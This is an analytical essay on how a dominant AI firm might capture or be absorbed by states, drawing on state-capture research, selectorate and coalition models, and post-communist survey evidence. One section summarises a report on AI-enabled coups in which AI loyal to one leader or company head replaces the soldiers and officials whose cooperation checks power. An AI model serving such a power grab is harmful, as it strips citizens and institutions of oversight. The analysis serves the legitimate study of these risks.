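# Which political regimes are most vulnerable to capture by a dominant AI firm

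## What it means for a firm to capture a state

State capture happens when private actors shape a country's laws, decrees, court rulings or policies for their own benefit, by legal or illegal means. Ministers stay in office and parliament still meets, but they serve the captor on the matters it cares about. Joel Hellman, then at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and Daniel Kaufmann, then at the World Bank, developed the idea in the late 1990s to describe the influence of a few very rich businessmen over the new governments of the former Soviet bloc. Researchers have since applied it to South Africa, Brazil, Hungary and many other countries.

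AI companies could become captors of this kind. A dominant AI firm is one that the government cannot readily replace, either because its AI is so far ahead or because so much of the country relies on it. Such a firm might come to write the rules of the state where it is based or of a state it sells to. The state might instead take over the firm. Which is more likely should depend a good deal on the political regime, because regimes differ in how many people a firm would have to win over and in what the rulers could do to it if they felt threatened.

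### Capture, corruption and lobbying

People use "capture" loosely, for almost any case of business getting its way, so an example may help. Suppose a country lets hospitals use software to rank patients for surgery only if a public agency has tested it. Suppose also that a company called Halden sells such software and would rather not have it tested.

Halden could pay an inspector to sign the certificate without running the test. This would be administrative corruption, which means paying officials to bend how a rule is applied without changing the rule itself. Halden's competitors would still have to pass the test. In *State Capture Matters*, Kaufmann recalls a senior official at the Ministry of Real Estate in Kyiv in the early 1990s who demanded tens of thousands of dollars in a private Vienna account before letting the World Bank rent an office. In *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman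 and Kaufmann told a South African judicial inquiry that even a large bribe to a politician is administrative corruption if it buys an exemption from an existing regulation, but state capture if it buys the regulation itself.

Halden could instead send its engineers to parliament's health committee to argue that the test is slow and costs lives. Surgeons, patients' groups and rival firms would argue back, and the committee would vote. This would be ordinary lobbying. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) called shaping the rules without private payments to officials "influence", and shaping them with such payments "capture". Hellman and Kaufmann later accepted that capture can be legal, because those in power decide what is legal and a firm with enough friends in parliament can have its methods made lawful. They give lobbying and campaign finance as examples.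 This broader definition seems right, but it leaves no clear line between capture and lobbying.

A third possibility is that the testing agency has no engineers who can judge the software, so it borrows Halden's. After some years it adopts Halden's in-house benchmark as the official test, which Halden then passes every time. This is regulatory capture, in which one agency serves the industry it regulates while parliament and the courts carry on as before. The idea is older than state capture, and the economist George Stigler made it famous in 1971.

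State capture would go further. Halden would pay for the campaigns of both main parties, one of its former executives would become health minister, and its lawyers would draft a bill that makes it the sole supplier, abolishes the test and stops patients from suing. Every step might be legal. In Kaufmann's terms, Halden would have gone from "taker" to "shaper" of the rules.

The last two cases are hard to prove. Halden's benchmark, for example, might simply be the best one available. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers find capture wherever a regulator disappoints them. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the new regulator could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have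 quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what Olney, who had a stake in the matter, predicted. They expect anyone who alleges capture to provide three things: an account of the public interest that others could dispute, evidence that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry, and evidence that the industry meant to cause the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it.

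Capture can be weak or strong. Under weak capture, regulation still does more good than having none. For example, a flawed safety test may still stop the worst software. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the rule or replaced the agency.

### Regulatory capture in AI policy

According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an industry is prone to regulatory capture when innovation is fast, firms know much more than their regulators, and resources are highly concentrated. AI has all of these features. It is harder to say whether capture has occurred. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewers showed each expert a table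 of ways industry can influence policy (the final version has 15) and asked which mattered most at the time.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 expert interviews by Wei and colleagues, who use the term for companies steering officials toward some problems and away from others, and supplying the measures officials use to judge the answers. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, academic capture (a firm funds or promotes researchers, who in turn advise government) in 10, and information management (a firm chooses what to disclose) in 9. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried about weak regulation, or none. Stigler's classic worry, that big firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep small firms out, rarely came up, and one economist thought it irrelevant in a business where a single training run can cost a billion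 dollars.

These numbers show which channels well-placed people had in mind, but not how far any channel moved a policy. In early 2024, the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI, so there was little for a firm to capture.

### Capture by the state, and absorption

In the first studies, the captors were private businessmen, and politicians could more or less be bought. Later work found many cases in which the politicians were the captors. Kaufmann therefore separates capture *of* the state, by firms or other outsiders, from capture *by* the state, in which rulers or parties bend public rules for private benefit. The difference affects which remedies work. Two countries may score equally badly on Kaufmann's index of state capture, but if the president is the captor in one of them, rules on campaign donations will do little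 there.

*State Capture and Inequality* (David-Barrett, 2021) describes business and political elites as dependent on each other in many present-day cases. In South Africa, President Jacob Zuma let the Gupta family influence appointments to the cabinet and to state companies, which brought the family large public contracts. Zuma, who was trying to avoid a trial over alleged bribery, needed protection, and the Guptas' television channel gave him friendly coverage, so it is not obvious who had captured whom. *State Capture* (Saunders and Malone, 2025) accordingly allows for captors inside the state, outside it or both at once, and includes foreign multinationals among them.

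A state absorbs a firm when it takes over the firm's main decisions through ownership, law or pressure. If rulers do this to enrich themselves, it is also capture by the state, but they may have other motives. A government that took over an AI company to keep spies away from its models would be absorbing it even if no official profited.

The opposite outcome is informal rule, in which a firm decides important public matters while elected or appointed officials formally remain in charge. This excludes companies that governed openly, such as the British East India Company, which by the 19th century had its own army and collected taxes. A firm that rules informally doesn't need its own tax collectors because it can rely on the government's.

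A scale runs from absorption to informal rule. Next to absorption, the firm has its own managers and plans but obeys rules it did not write. In the middle, the firm and the government bargain, because each has something the other wants and each can refuse. Further along is state capture, where the firm gets the laws it asks for. At the far end, informal rule, officials consult the firm before they make any important decision and do not go against its answer. In the hospital example, the ministry would tell Halden which patients come first if it were at the absorption end, and would ask Halden which patients come first if it were at the informal rule end.

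A practical way to place a firm on this scale is to look for occasions when officials could have said no. These are easier to identify than whether a policy served the public interest, which people will continue to dispute. A firm can sit at several points on the scale at once, for example by dictating the law on data centres while obeying the law on pensions. Saunders and Malone similarly note that captors may control an institution wholly or only in part. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms already decide what frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Where they decide these things because no government has made a rule, this is not capture. It would become capture if they worked to prevent such rules against the public interest.

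### What an AI firm can offer, and what it needs

A firm and a government each draw bargaining power from what they can withhold from the other. An AI firm has its models and often the computing power to run them, which few governments could supply for themselves. It may also have systems that find flaws in a country's networks, which can be used to repair those flaws or exploit them. It can automate administration, from tax assessment to surveillance, and once a ministry has let go the staff who used to do the work, switching the system off becomes a serious threat. It also has money for campaigns, investment and jobs.

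Firms can refuse services to a state as well as sell them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) discusses a dispute in which Anthropic refused to lift two limits on how the US government could use its Claude models. The paper treats the dispute as a question of whether a company has the authority to deny the state a service for purposes the state has declared lawful. The government's response included a threat to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry for national defence.

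In return, the firm needs mostly physical things. It needs advanced chips, and governments can restrict their sale. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a small number of factories make virtually all of the high-end ones. It needs enough electricity to be a concern for national grids, and permits for the buildings that use it. It also needs legal protection, for instance from copyright suits, competition authorities or other lawmakers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which Google asked for a federal law to override the AI laws of individual American states, and another in which OpenAI complained that such state laws were a burden.

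These needs give a government leverage only if the firm meets them on that government's territory or within its reach. A country with no chip industry and no large data centres has little to cut off. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and almost every other state gets its access over the internet from foreign companies.

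A gain for an AI firm or a state does not always come at the other's expense. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts dealings between AI firms and states into four kinds, according to which one acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other, and gives an example of each.

| Who acts | Strengthens the other | Weakens the other |
|---|---|---|
| The state | The Trump administration repeals AI safety rules and promotes Stargate, a data-centre plan of up to $500 billion | The European Union sets binding rules for large platforms, with fines of up to 6 per cent of yearly turnover |
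| The firm | DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, supplies models for government services and censors their answers as the law requires | Meta's platforms carry Russian propaganda into the American election of 2016 |

The Meta case fits the framework awkwardly because Russian operatives used the platforms, and Singh and Reuel admit that they cannot tell whether such a company means to undermine a state or merely fails to stop others from doing so. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires intent, so the case would not count as capture under it. The framework also has no measure of how much power changes hands, and its cases come only from great powers. Its most useful suggestion is that a firm that helps a government watch its citizens strengthens that government at first, but the government may come to depend on the tools, and so on the firm.

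In a list of developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, Barnett classes the political influence of AI companies as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. If they are correct, a firm that has made itself indispensable is harder to dislodge than one whose influence comes only from lobbying.

No AI firm dominates the world market in late 2026, so a single dominant firm is hypothetical. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's models equal in quality in November, with annualized revenue of about $81 billion and $70 billion respectively. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, also counts two leaders, but thinks OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", meaning it could raise new money only at a lower valuation. Both firms also face competition from open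 models, which anyone can download and run. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that these models can now do many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic rich. For now, a government that falls out with one supplier can switch to another. But a particular country might have built its tax office and hospitals around one firm's systems, and that firm would then be dominant there regardless of the world market.

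### Four kinds of regime

In a lobbying-heavy democracy, private money legally pays for much of campaigning and policy advice. The United States is the clearest example. A firm there can openly pay for access to policymakers, but so can its opponents. It also has to deal with legislators and courts, and with voters who can remove its political allies from office.

In a personalist autocracy, one person rather than a party or an army controls appointments and policy, as Suharto came to do in Indonesia. A single-party state, such as China, is a dictatorship in which one organised party controls appointments, policy and careers. The party has members inside ministries and large companies, and it outlives any one leader.

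A weak state, such as Liberia in the 1920s, cannot reliably tax, enforce its laws or staff its own services. Unlike the other three properties, weakness concerns what rulers can carry out rather than how they come to rule. A weak state can therefore be a democracy or a dictatorship, and a dictator who controls the capital may be unable to enforce his orders on a company's estate a day's journey away.

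Real countries mix the types. Voters in Sri Lanka chose their government in 2019. According to Saunders and Malone, members of the Rajapaksa family then served as president, prime minister and members of parliament, while relatives and allies took posts in ministries and state companies. Sri Lanka was thus an electoral democracy with a good deal of personal rule. Countries also move from one type to another, and capture may be part of the reason. Kaufmann suggests, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that heavily captured democracies are more likely to slide into autocracy.

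## Whom a ruler needs, and when a strong ally becomes a threat

To capture a state, a firm must become one of the supporters its ruler cannot do without, or win over enough of them. The difficulty depends on how many such supporters there are and how easily the ruler could replace one. Political scientists have a theory of what rulers give in return for support. Economists have modelled when allies turn on the strongest among them, and how a rich minority can get its way despite elections. This work was not about AI firms, so applying it to them is an inference that nobody has tested statistically.

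### What a ruler pays for loyalty

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, and they describe every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition (W) is the supporters the leader must keep to stay in power.

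*Political Competition and Economic Growth*, an earlier article by the same four authors (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 2001), gives examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was nearly the whole adult population, since almost anyone had a tiny chance of rising to influence, but the winning coalition was small. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage, but he needed only the support of the Republican Guard and his own clan.

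A leader can spend her budget on public goods, which benefit everyone, such as defence or the rule of law, or on private goods, which go only to her coalition, such as a monopoly or a licence to take bribes. She keeps whatever she does not spend. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. If she needs 100, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when she needs 50 of them.

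Supporters also compare what they have with what a challenger would give them. In a Harvard talk transcribed in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita explained that a challenger can promise a great deal on the first day, because he can empty the treasury. But he cannot credibly promise to keep his new supporters, because once in office he will learn whom he trusts and drop the rest. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W divided by S.

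Suppose a leader divides a budget of 1,000 a year equally among his supporters, as private goods, in a country with a selectorate (S) of 1,000 people. If the winning coalition (W) has 10 members, each gets 100. A member who defects has a 1 per cent chance of getting 100 a year from the new leader, so his expected income is 1. If W is 500, each member gets 2 and a defector has an even chance of getting 2, so his expected income is also 1. Supporters are therefore more loyal when W/S is low, because a defector from the small coalition loses 99 per cent of his expected income, while a defector from the large one loses half.

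Loyal supporters are also cheap, so the leader need not share out everything. Suppose people value a payment next year at 90 per cent of the same payment now. A steady income of g a year is then worth 10g today, of which 9g lies in the future. The challenger can offer an equal share of the whole budget at once, and after that a W/S chance of the regular payment. In a stripped-down version of the authors' model, the leader keeps a supporter when

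10g = (budget ÷ W) + 9g × (W ÷ S)

When W is 10, g is about 10, and the leader spends about 101 in total and keeps 899. When W is 500, g is about 0.36, and she has to spend 182.

### How well the theory has stood up

The size of a winning coalition is hard to measure, especially in a dictatorship. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated it from existing data on political institutions, and they conceded in the book that their measures were "crude and primitive". In the 2001 article, India, Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Gorbachev's Soviet Union in 1990 all score 0.75 for coalition size. The researchers offer an explanation for each. Local patrons in India deliver votes in blocs, so a party leader needs the patrons more than the voters, while Lee may have had broader support than his country's democracy score suggests. Even so, an index that gives these three countries the same score is not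 much help in telling a single-party state from a democracy.

The best-known attack on *The Logic of Political Survival* was on its statistics. The book's main regressions were supposed to show that the size of the winning coalition (W) matters even after controlling for democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008) re-ran them in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*. W and democracy rise and fall together, but the regressions controlled only for the part of democracy that W and the size of the selectorate (S) could not account for. This attributes to W everything it has in common with democracy, and Clarke and Stone prove that it changes W's estimated coefficient in the same way as leaving democracy out.

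When Clarke and Stone put democracy back into the analysis, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or turned significant in the opposite direction. For instance, the book had reported that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, and they found that estimate to be more than four times too large. They allow that the theory may still be right and the data at fault.

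In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests without that method. Coalition size now had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. In the Harvard talk, Bueno de Mesquita showed further regressions, which he called "quick and dirty". Larger coalitions were again associated with more public goods and a smaller share of private ones.

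Leaders who answer to more people do seem to provide more public goods, although it is still unclear how much of this is due to coalition size and how much to the rest of democracy. There is less evidence that a low W/S makes supporters loyal. In the book's data, W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99, so they are effectively the same variable statistically, and the loyalty claim rests mostly on theoretical argument.

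Another objection is that some supporters carry more weight than others. Generals have troops and tycoons have money, which they may keep when the leader falls. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues openly assume that all supporters carry equal weight to keep the mathematics simple, but a dominant AI firm would break that assumption completely.

### A supporter whom nobody can replace

Suppose Halden, the software company from the hospital example, now runs the tax office, the payments system and the army's logistics, and no one else could run them. Any challenger would need Halden as much as the present leader does. Its chance of a place in the next coalition is therefore 100 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the condition for keeping it loyal becomes 10g = 100 + 9g, so g = 100. Halden risks nothing by defecting, so the leader has to pay it the full share, about ten times what she pays anyone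 else.

| | W = 10 | W = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the whole budget | 100 | 2 |
| What an ordinary defector can expect each year | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly price of an ordinary supporter | 10 | 0.36 |
| Yearly price of an irreplaceable firm | 100 | 2 |
| Leader's yearly bill without such a firm | 101 | 182 |
| Leader's yearly bill with such a firm | 191 | 183 |

In the small coalition, one irreplaceable member nearly doubles the leader's bill. In the large coalition she would hardly notice it.

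Even 100 is probably too low, because it assumes that a challenger offers everyone the same. A challenger who cannot win without Halden has good reason to offer it more. The leader is safe as long as Halden stays with her, since no challenger can assemble a winning coalition without it. She could then pay the other nine less, or drop some of them. The coalition of ten would be shrinking toward a coalition of two, the leader and the firm, and the firm would be close to ruling informally.

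She can also end her dependence on the firm by building up a rival supplier or taking Halden over. With W at 10, Halden costs her 90 a year more than an ordinary supporter, so ending the dependence is worth roughly 900 in today's money, nearly a whole year's budget. With W at 500, it is worth about 16. So the ruler with the most reason to fear the firm also has the most reason to absorb it. A small coalition pushes a country toward one end of the scale or the other, informal rule or absorption, depending on whether the ruler is able to take the firm over.

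A personalist autocrat usually has a tiny coalition and a large pool of people who would like to join it. Such a ruler can easily keep ordinary businessmen in line by threatening to replace them. That threat doesn't work on a firm without substitutes, but there are few courts or rivals to stop the ruler from seizing it. The ruler seems likely to do so unless the firm's technology would stop working under the ruler's control.

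In a single-party state, the selectorate is roughly the party's members and the winning coalition is its top leadership. The party has as strong a motive to absorb the firm as a personalist ruler does, and it is better able to do so because it may already have members inside the firm. It can replace the firm's owners even when no other firm could do the same work.

A lobbying-heavy democracy has a large coalition. Its leader gains little by absorbing the firm, and the law makes that hard to do. The firm gains little from its own vote, but it could gain more by becoming something like the patrons in India. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe the same pattern in Boss Tweed's New York and in Mexico under its old ruling party, where leaders had to satisfy a few people who could each deliver many votes. A company that pays for a large part of a party's campaigns could be in a similar position,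 though money delivers votes less reliably than a patron does. The most likely result is capture on the issues the firm cares about most and voters notice least.

This arithmetic assumes that the leader controls the budget, so it applies least well to a weak state. If most of her revenue comes from the firm, the firm is buying her loyalty. She may also lack the staff to run whatever she seizes. Informal rule is most likely in such states. The source of her revenue may also affect how she treats everyone else, because a government that lives on one company's payments needs its taxpayers less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* extends the theory to leaders who face a threat of revolution. Such leaders can suppress freedoms that help people organise, or they can buy people off with more public goods, and the choice depends partly on where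 the government's revenue comes from.

### When allies expel the strongest among them

Both the leader and her other allies might want to get rid of the firm. Rulers have good reason to watch the people around them. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), study which group ends up in charge when nobody can make a binding promise. In their model, each player has a fixed amount of power, which could stand for guns, money or followers. Any group with more than half of the current coalition's power can expel the rest, who lose everything. Those who remain can then do the same to one another, so each player has to consider whether he would be expelled next before he joins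 a purge.

If three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could expel the third. But the stronger of the remaining two would then hold a majority and expel the weaker. The weaker player foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three stay together.

If a fourth player with a power of 10 joins, the total is 22, and the original three, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, together have 12, which is a majority. They already know that a coalition of the three of them is stable, so they expel the strongest player. He cannot save himself by offering some of them a deal. If he joined with the players who have 4 and 5, he would hold 10 of their combined 19, a majority, and could then expel them both, so they would be foolish to accept.

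If the fourth player has a power of 13, he outweighs the other three together and rules alone.

Suppose the four players are an army with power 5, a security service with 4, a ruling family with 3, and an AI firm. In the model, the ruling coalition is the weakest group that has a majority of the power and would hold together, because members divide the spoils in proportion to their power and so prefer weaker partners. Leaving aside exact ties, what happens to the firm depends on its power as follows.

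| Power of the firm | Who rules | What happens to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Army, security service, family | The others drop it as useless |
| 1 to 5 | Security service, family, firm | It stays, and the army goes |
| 5 to 12 | Army, security service, family | The others expel it |
| Above 12 | Firm | It rules alone |

Once the firm is strong enough to be useful, the danger it faces rises with its strength and then drops sharply. It would do better with a power of 4.5, which would bring it 39 per cent of the spoils, than with a power of 11, which would bring it nothing. An ambitious firm might be safest keeping its power modest, or making it look modest, until it can pass 12 in one jump. For the same reason, its allies would want to act early.

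In practice, expelling a company would mean absorbing it, as when the Russian state broke up the oil company Yukos. This might work less well with an AI firm, because engineers can emigrate, whereas oil stays in the ground, so a government that seized the firm might lose much of what made it powerful. The model also assumes that everyone's power is known, although outsiders may find it hard to judge how far ahead an AI firm is. And it applies only where losers have no protection. In a country with working courts, people who lose a political fight usually keep their property, as Elon Musk kept his companies after his quarrel with President Trump in 2025.

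Allies in a dictatorship sometimes find ways to protect themselves. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which lieutenants will not support a leader who could cheat them later, so the leader accepts limits on her power and keeps their support only while she respects them. They also point to regimes in which several factions share power because none can defeat the others. A dominant AI firm could end up in such an arrangement, in the middle of the scale between absorption and informal rule.

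### How a rich minority can offset elections

Elections may not protect a democracy against all this, even though they give power to people who have no money or guns. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) distinguish the formal power that people have under a constitution, such as the vote, from the informal power that groups get through wealth, weapons or organisation. They argue that if a reform gives citizens more formal power, an elite can respond by gaining more informal power, for instance through bribes or control of parties.

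In their model, an elite and the citizens compete each year, and whichever side has more power sets the economic rules. The elite is small and each member has a lot to gain, so they pay for influence. Each citizen has little to gain and leaves the effort to others, so the citizens' strength comes from the vote and occasional protests.

Suppose the vote gives citizens 20 units of power, and an elite of ten firms can buy power at $1 million per unit. If each firm spends $2 million more a year than it would under a dictatorship, the elite fully offsets the vote and gets its way as often as it would under a dictatorship. If money buys less power in a democracy than in a dictatorship, the elite offsets only part of the vote.

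The elite may not even want to abolish elections. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that overthrowing a democracy is harder than changing its economic policy. The outcome can then be a "captured democracy", in which elections continue and citizens get some of the public services they want, but the economic rules favour the elite. Under some conditions the elite gets its preferred rules more often than it would in a dictatorship, because the chance of ending democracy gives it an extra reason to invest in power. Acemoglu and Robinson note that this last result depends on their mathematical assumptions. A captured democracy in their sense is a case of state capture, and if the elite were a single firm, it could amount to informal rule by that firm.

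The historical example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept a plantation economy with cheap labour until the middle of the 20th century. They made it hard for workers to move away, took the vote back from black citizens, and used intimidation and lynching. The case shows that an elite can undo a large change in formal power, but not that it could have done so with money alone, which is an AI firm's main political resource.

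In the model, the elite invests more when it has more to gain, and a dominant AI firm with no competitors would have a great deal to gain. The elite also invests more when it cares more about the future, as companies do when they expect most of their profits to come later. A smaller elite is more likely to hold power because its members are less tempted to leave the spending to one another, and a single firm would not have that problem. Here too, Acemoglu and Robinson say that the effect of numbers could go either way under more general assumptions. But AI firms are now rivals with different interests, and when they pay for opposing campaigns, their money partly cancels out, which the model does not allow for.

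A slightly stronger democracy can make matters worse, because the elite has more to fear from it and spends more to offset it. But once the citizens' advantage is large enough, the elite stops trying and democracy becomes permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson also suggest limiting what elites can do in democratic politics and reducing the rents they are fighting over, for example through competition. For AI, this would mean tight rules on political money and more than one capable supplier.

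### If AI replaces the people a ruler needs

All of these models assume that power depends on other people. Egorov and Sonin write that "no dictator rules alone", and even the harshest ruler needs soldiers who obey and officials who turn up for work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that this could change. Dependence on soldiers, civil servants and workers spreads power through society, because they can refuse to cooperate and so have to be won over. AI that could do their jobs and was loyal to one person would remove that check. According to the report, this could happen in democracies as well as dictatorships, and the person could be a head of state or the head of an AI company.

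The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields and that institutions have put to work. According to the report, this was far beyond the AI of 2025. Forethought expects pressure to make such systems follow the law, especially in armies and governments, and does not expect them to be slavishly loyal to a leader by default. But it worries that a determined leader could overcome this pressure.

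Forethought in effect claims that AI shrinks what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition, though it doesn't use the theory's terms. If so, the theory suggests that leaders would provide fewer public goods. In the example with a $20 public good, a leader who needs only two supporters can pay them $500 each, and neither would give that up for better schools.

AI might also free dictators from having to choose between competent and loyal subordinates. Egorov and Sonin argue that dictators often end up with loyal but incompetent subordinates because able ones are more likely to betray them. A ruler with capable and obedient AI might govern better and be harder to remove.

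A smaller coalition makes the firm that supplies the AI more important, as long as the ruler cannot run the systems without the firm's help. If she needs only two supporters and one of them is Halden, the full price of Halden's loyalty rises from 100 to 500, half of her budget. By the same arithmetic, ending that dependence would be worth about 4,500 to her, or four and a half years' revenue. AI of this kind would therefore raise the stakes of the contest between ruler and firm, but it would not determine who wins. If the ruler's own staff could run the systems, she would no longer need the firm or the officials the systems replaced.

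Forethought proposes that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the ruler could replace Halden, she would not have to pay it more than an ordinary supporter. This would protect her from the firm, but it would not protect citizens from her if every provider's systems obeyed only her. That is presumably why Forethought also wants rules that stop government AI from serving partisan interests, and limits on how many military systems any one person can command.

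## Post-communist economies: early winners who blocked reform

After communist rule collapsed in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, about 27 countries began replacing their planned economies with markets. Their governments had to hand out state property and write commercial law at the same time, so people who got rich early could still influence the rules. The countries started with similar economies, but their politics soon diverged widely, which makes them useful for studying which governments the newly rich could capture.

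### The losers who were supposed to stop reform

In the early 1990s, most advisers expected trouble from the people reform would hurt. Ending subsidies closes factories and freeing prices makes bread more expensive, while the benefits may take years to arrive. Living standards would then follow a J-curve, falling at first and later rising above where they began. The political scientist Adam Przeworski called the dip the "valley of transition". Voters might throw the reformers out before living standards recovered, so advisers usually recommended shielding reformers from voters, for instance by giving more power to the executive or to appointed experts.

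However, Hellman's *Winners Take All* (1998) found that when voters removed reform governments in six of the 11 countries that had reformed most, the successors kept nearly all of the reforms. Socialist parties that won elections in Hungary and Lithuania even introduced tough programmes to stabilise the economy. Across the region, Hellman found only two declines in the World Bank's liberalisation scores between 1989 and 1994, both small.

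The most effective opponents of reform were people who had already gained from it. Managers who had become owners of their factories stripped the assets and resisted rules on corporate governance. Bankers who profited from distorted financial markets opposed stabilisation. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions, and organised criminals undermined the new legal system.

### How half a reform makes a fortune

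Suppose the manager of a state oil company can buy oil at home at a controlled price of $10 a tonne, while it sells abroad for $100. A first reform lets him export it, so he makes $90 on every tonne, or $90 million a year if he exports a million tonnes.

A second reform would free the domestic price, which would rise toward $100 and wipe out the manager's margin. If this made the country $1 billion a year richer, shared equally among 50 million people, each person would gain $20 a year. The manager would also lose $90 million, so he would fight the second reform as hard as he fought for the first. For everyone else, $20 is hardly enough to justify campaigning for the reform.

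Hellman describes several real versions of this trade. Where governments freed prices but left monopolies intact, the monopolists could charge more. Where they privatised companies but did not reform the credit system, managers took subsidised loans meant for production and lent the money at high interest.

The early winners wanted to stop reform at the point where it paid them most, not to bring back communism. They had good opportunities to do this because reform is a long series of separate decisions, many of them made between elections, and a winner has to block only those that threaten his own income. Hellman calls the result a "partial reform equilibrium", in which everyone else is stuck bearing the costs of reform without getting most of the benefits.

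If Hellman is right, countries that stopped halfway through reform should have had the deepest slumps and the largest gains at the top. He sorted the countries by how far they had liberalised, leaving out those at war, and measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is higher when incomes are more unequal.

| Reform group | Output in 1994, as % of 1989 | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Average changes of chief executive by end of 1995 |
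|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% | Just over 3.5 |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% | Just over 3.5 |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% | 1 or fewer |
| Slow | 72 | 30% | 1 or fewer |

Output fell least in the countries that reformed most, and it fell further in the half-reformed countries than in those that had barely begun to reform. The income share of the richest fifth of the population rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points among advanced reformers and 7.8 points among high intermediate reformers. In Russia it rose by 20 points. Hellman says that one cannot infer causation from these figures, and he had inequality data for only some of the countries.

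### More elections, more reform

Governments that were safe from voters reformed least, although the J-curve view implies that they should have reformed furthest. Poland, one of the most radical reformers, had seven prime ministers and three presidents between 1990 and 1997. In the two groups that had liberalised most, the average government lasted about 25 months. Among the slow reformers, only Ukraine and Belarus had changed their chief executive.

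Hellman also found that the extent of reform correlated with political rights, as rated by the American democracy monitor Freedom House (0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and with the size of governing coalitions (0.72). So governments that faced competitive elections and had more parties to satisfy tended to reform more than insulated ones.

He suggests two reasons. The losers from half-finished reform outnumber the winners, and in an open system they can punish politicians who side with the winners. A broad government also has more groups demanding a share of the rents. If the oil manager split his $90 million with one president, both would be very rich. If he needed the consent of five parties, each with its own backers to reward, the shares would be smaller and full reform would look better. Selectorate theory makes much the same prediction, since private goods are a poor way to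 satisfy a large coalition.

However, elections did not restrain the winners everywhere. The high intermediate group changed governments as often as the advanced group, yet its inequality rose more than twice as fast. Geography may also explain part of the pattern, because countries close to Western Europe had reasons to adopt both democracy and markets. Hellman also did not measure the winners' power directly; he measured how open each political system was and assumed that the winners had less power in more open ones.

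### Asking firms who had bought the law

In 1999 the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) took a more direct approach and surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. As Hellman and Kaufmann describe in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, interviewers met managers or owners face to face. They visited 125 to 150 firms in most countries, 250 each in Poland and Ukraine, and 550 in Russia.

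The interviewers asked whether private payments to public officials had directly and significantly affected the firm's business. They asked separately about parliamentary votes, government decrees, central bank decisions, criminal court rulings, commercial court rulings, and payments to political parties. Hellman and colleagues averaged the share of firms that said yes across these six areas to get a "capture economy index" for each country.

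Azerbaijan scored highest, at 41, followed by Moldova at 37 and Russia and Ukraine at 32. Hungary and Slovenia, both at 7, were among the lowest, but so were Belarus at 8 and Uzbekistan at 6.

The low scores probably have two different explanations. Hungary and Slovenia had competitive elections and had reformed extensively. Belarus and Uzbekistan were dictatorships that had reformed little, so they had few private businessmen rich enough to buy a law, and the state could give orders to most large firms. They were near the absorption end of the scale from absorption to informal rule. Capture was generally worst in countries between these two groups, where reform had created private fortunes but there were few limits on their owners. Latvia and Azerbaijan are exceptions to this pattern. Latvia scored 30 despite free elections and frequent changes of government, and Azerbaijan had an authoritarian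 president.

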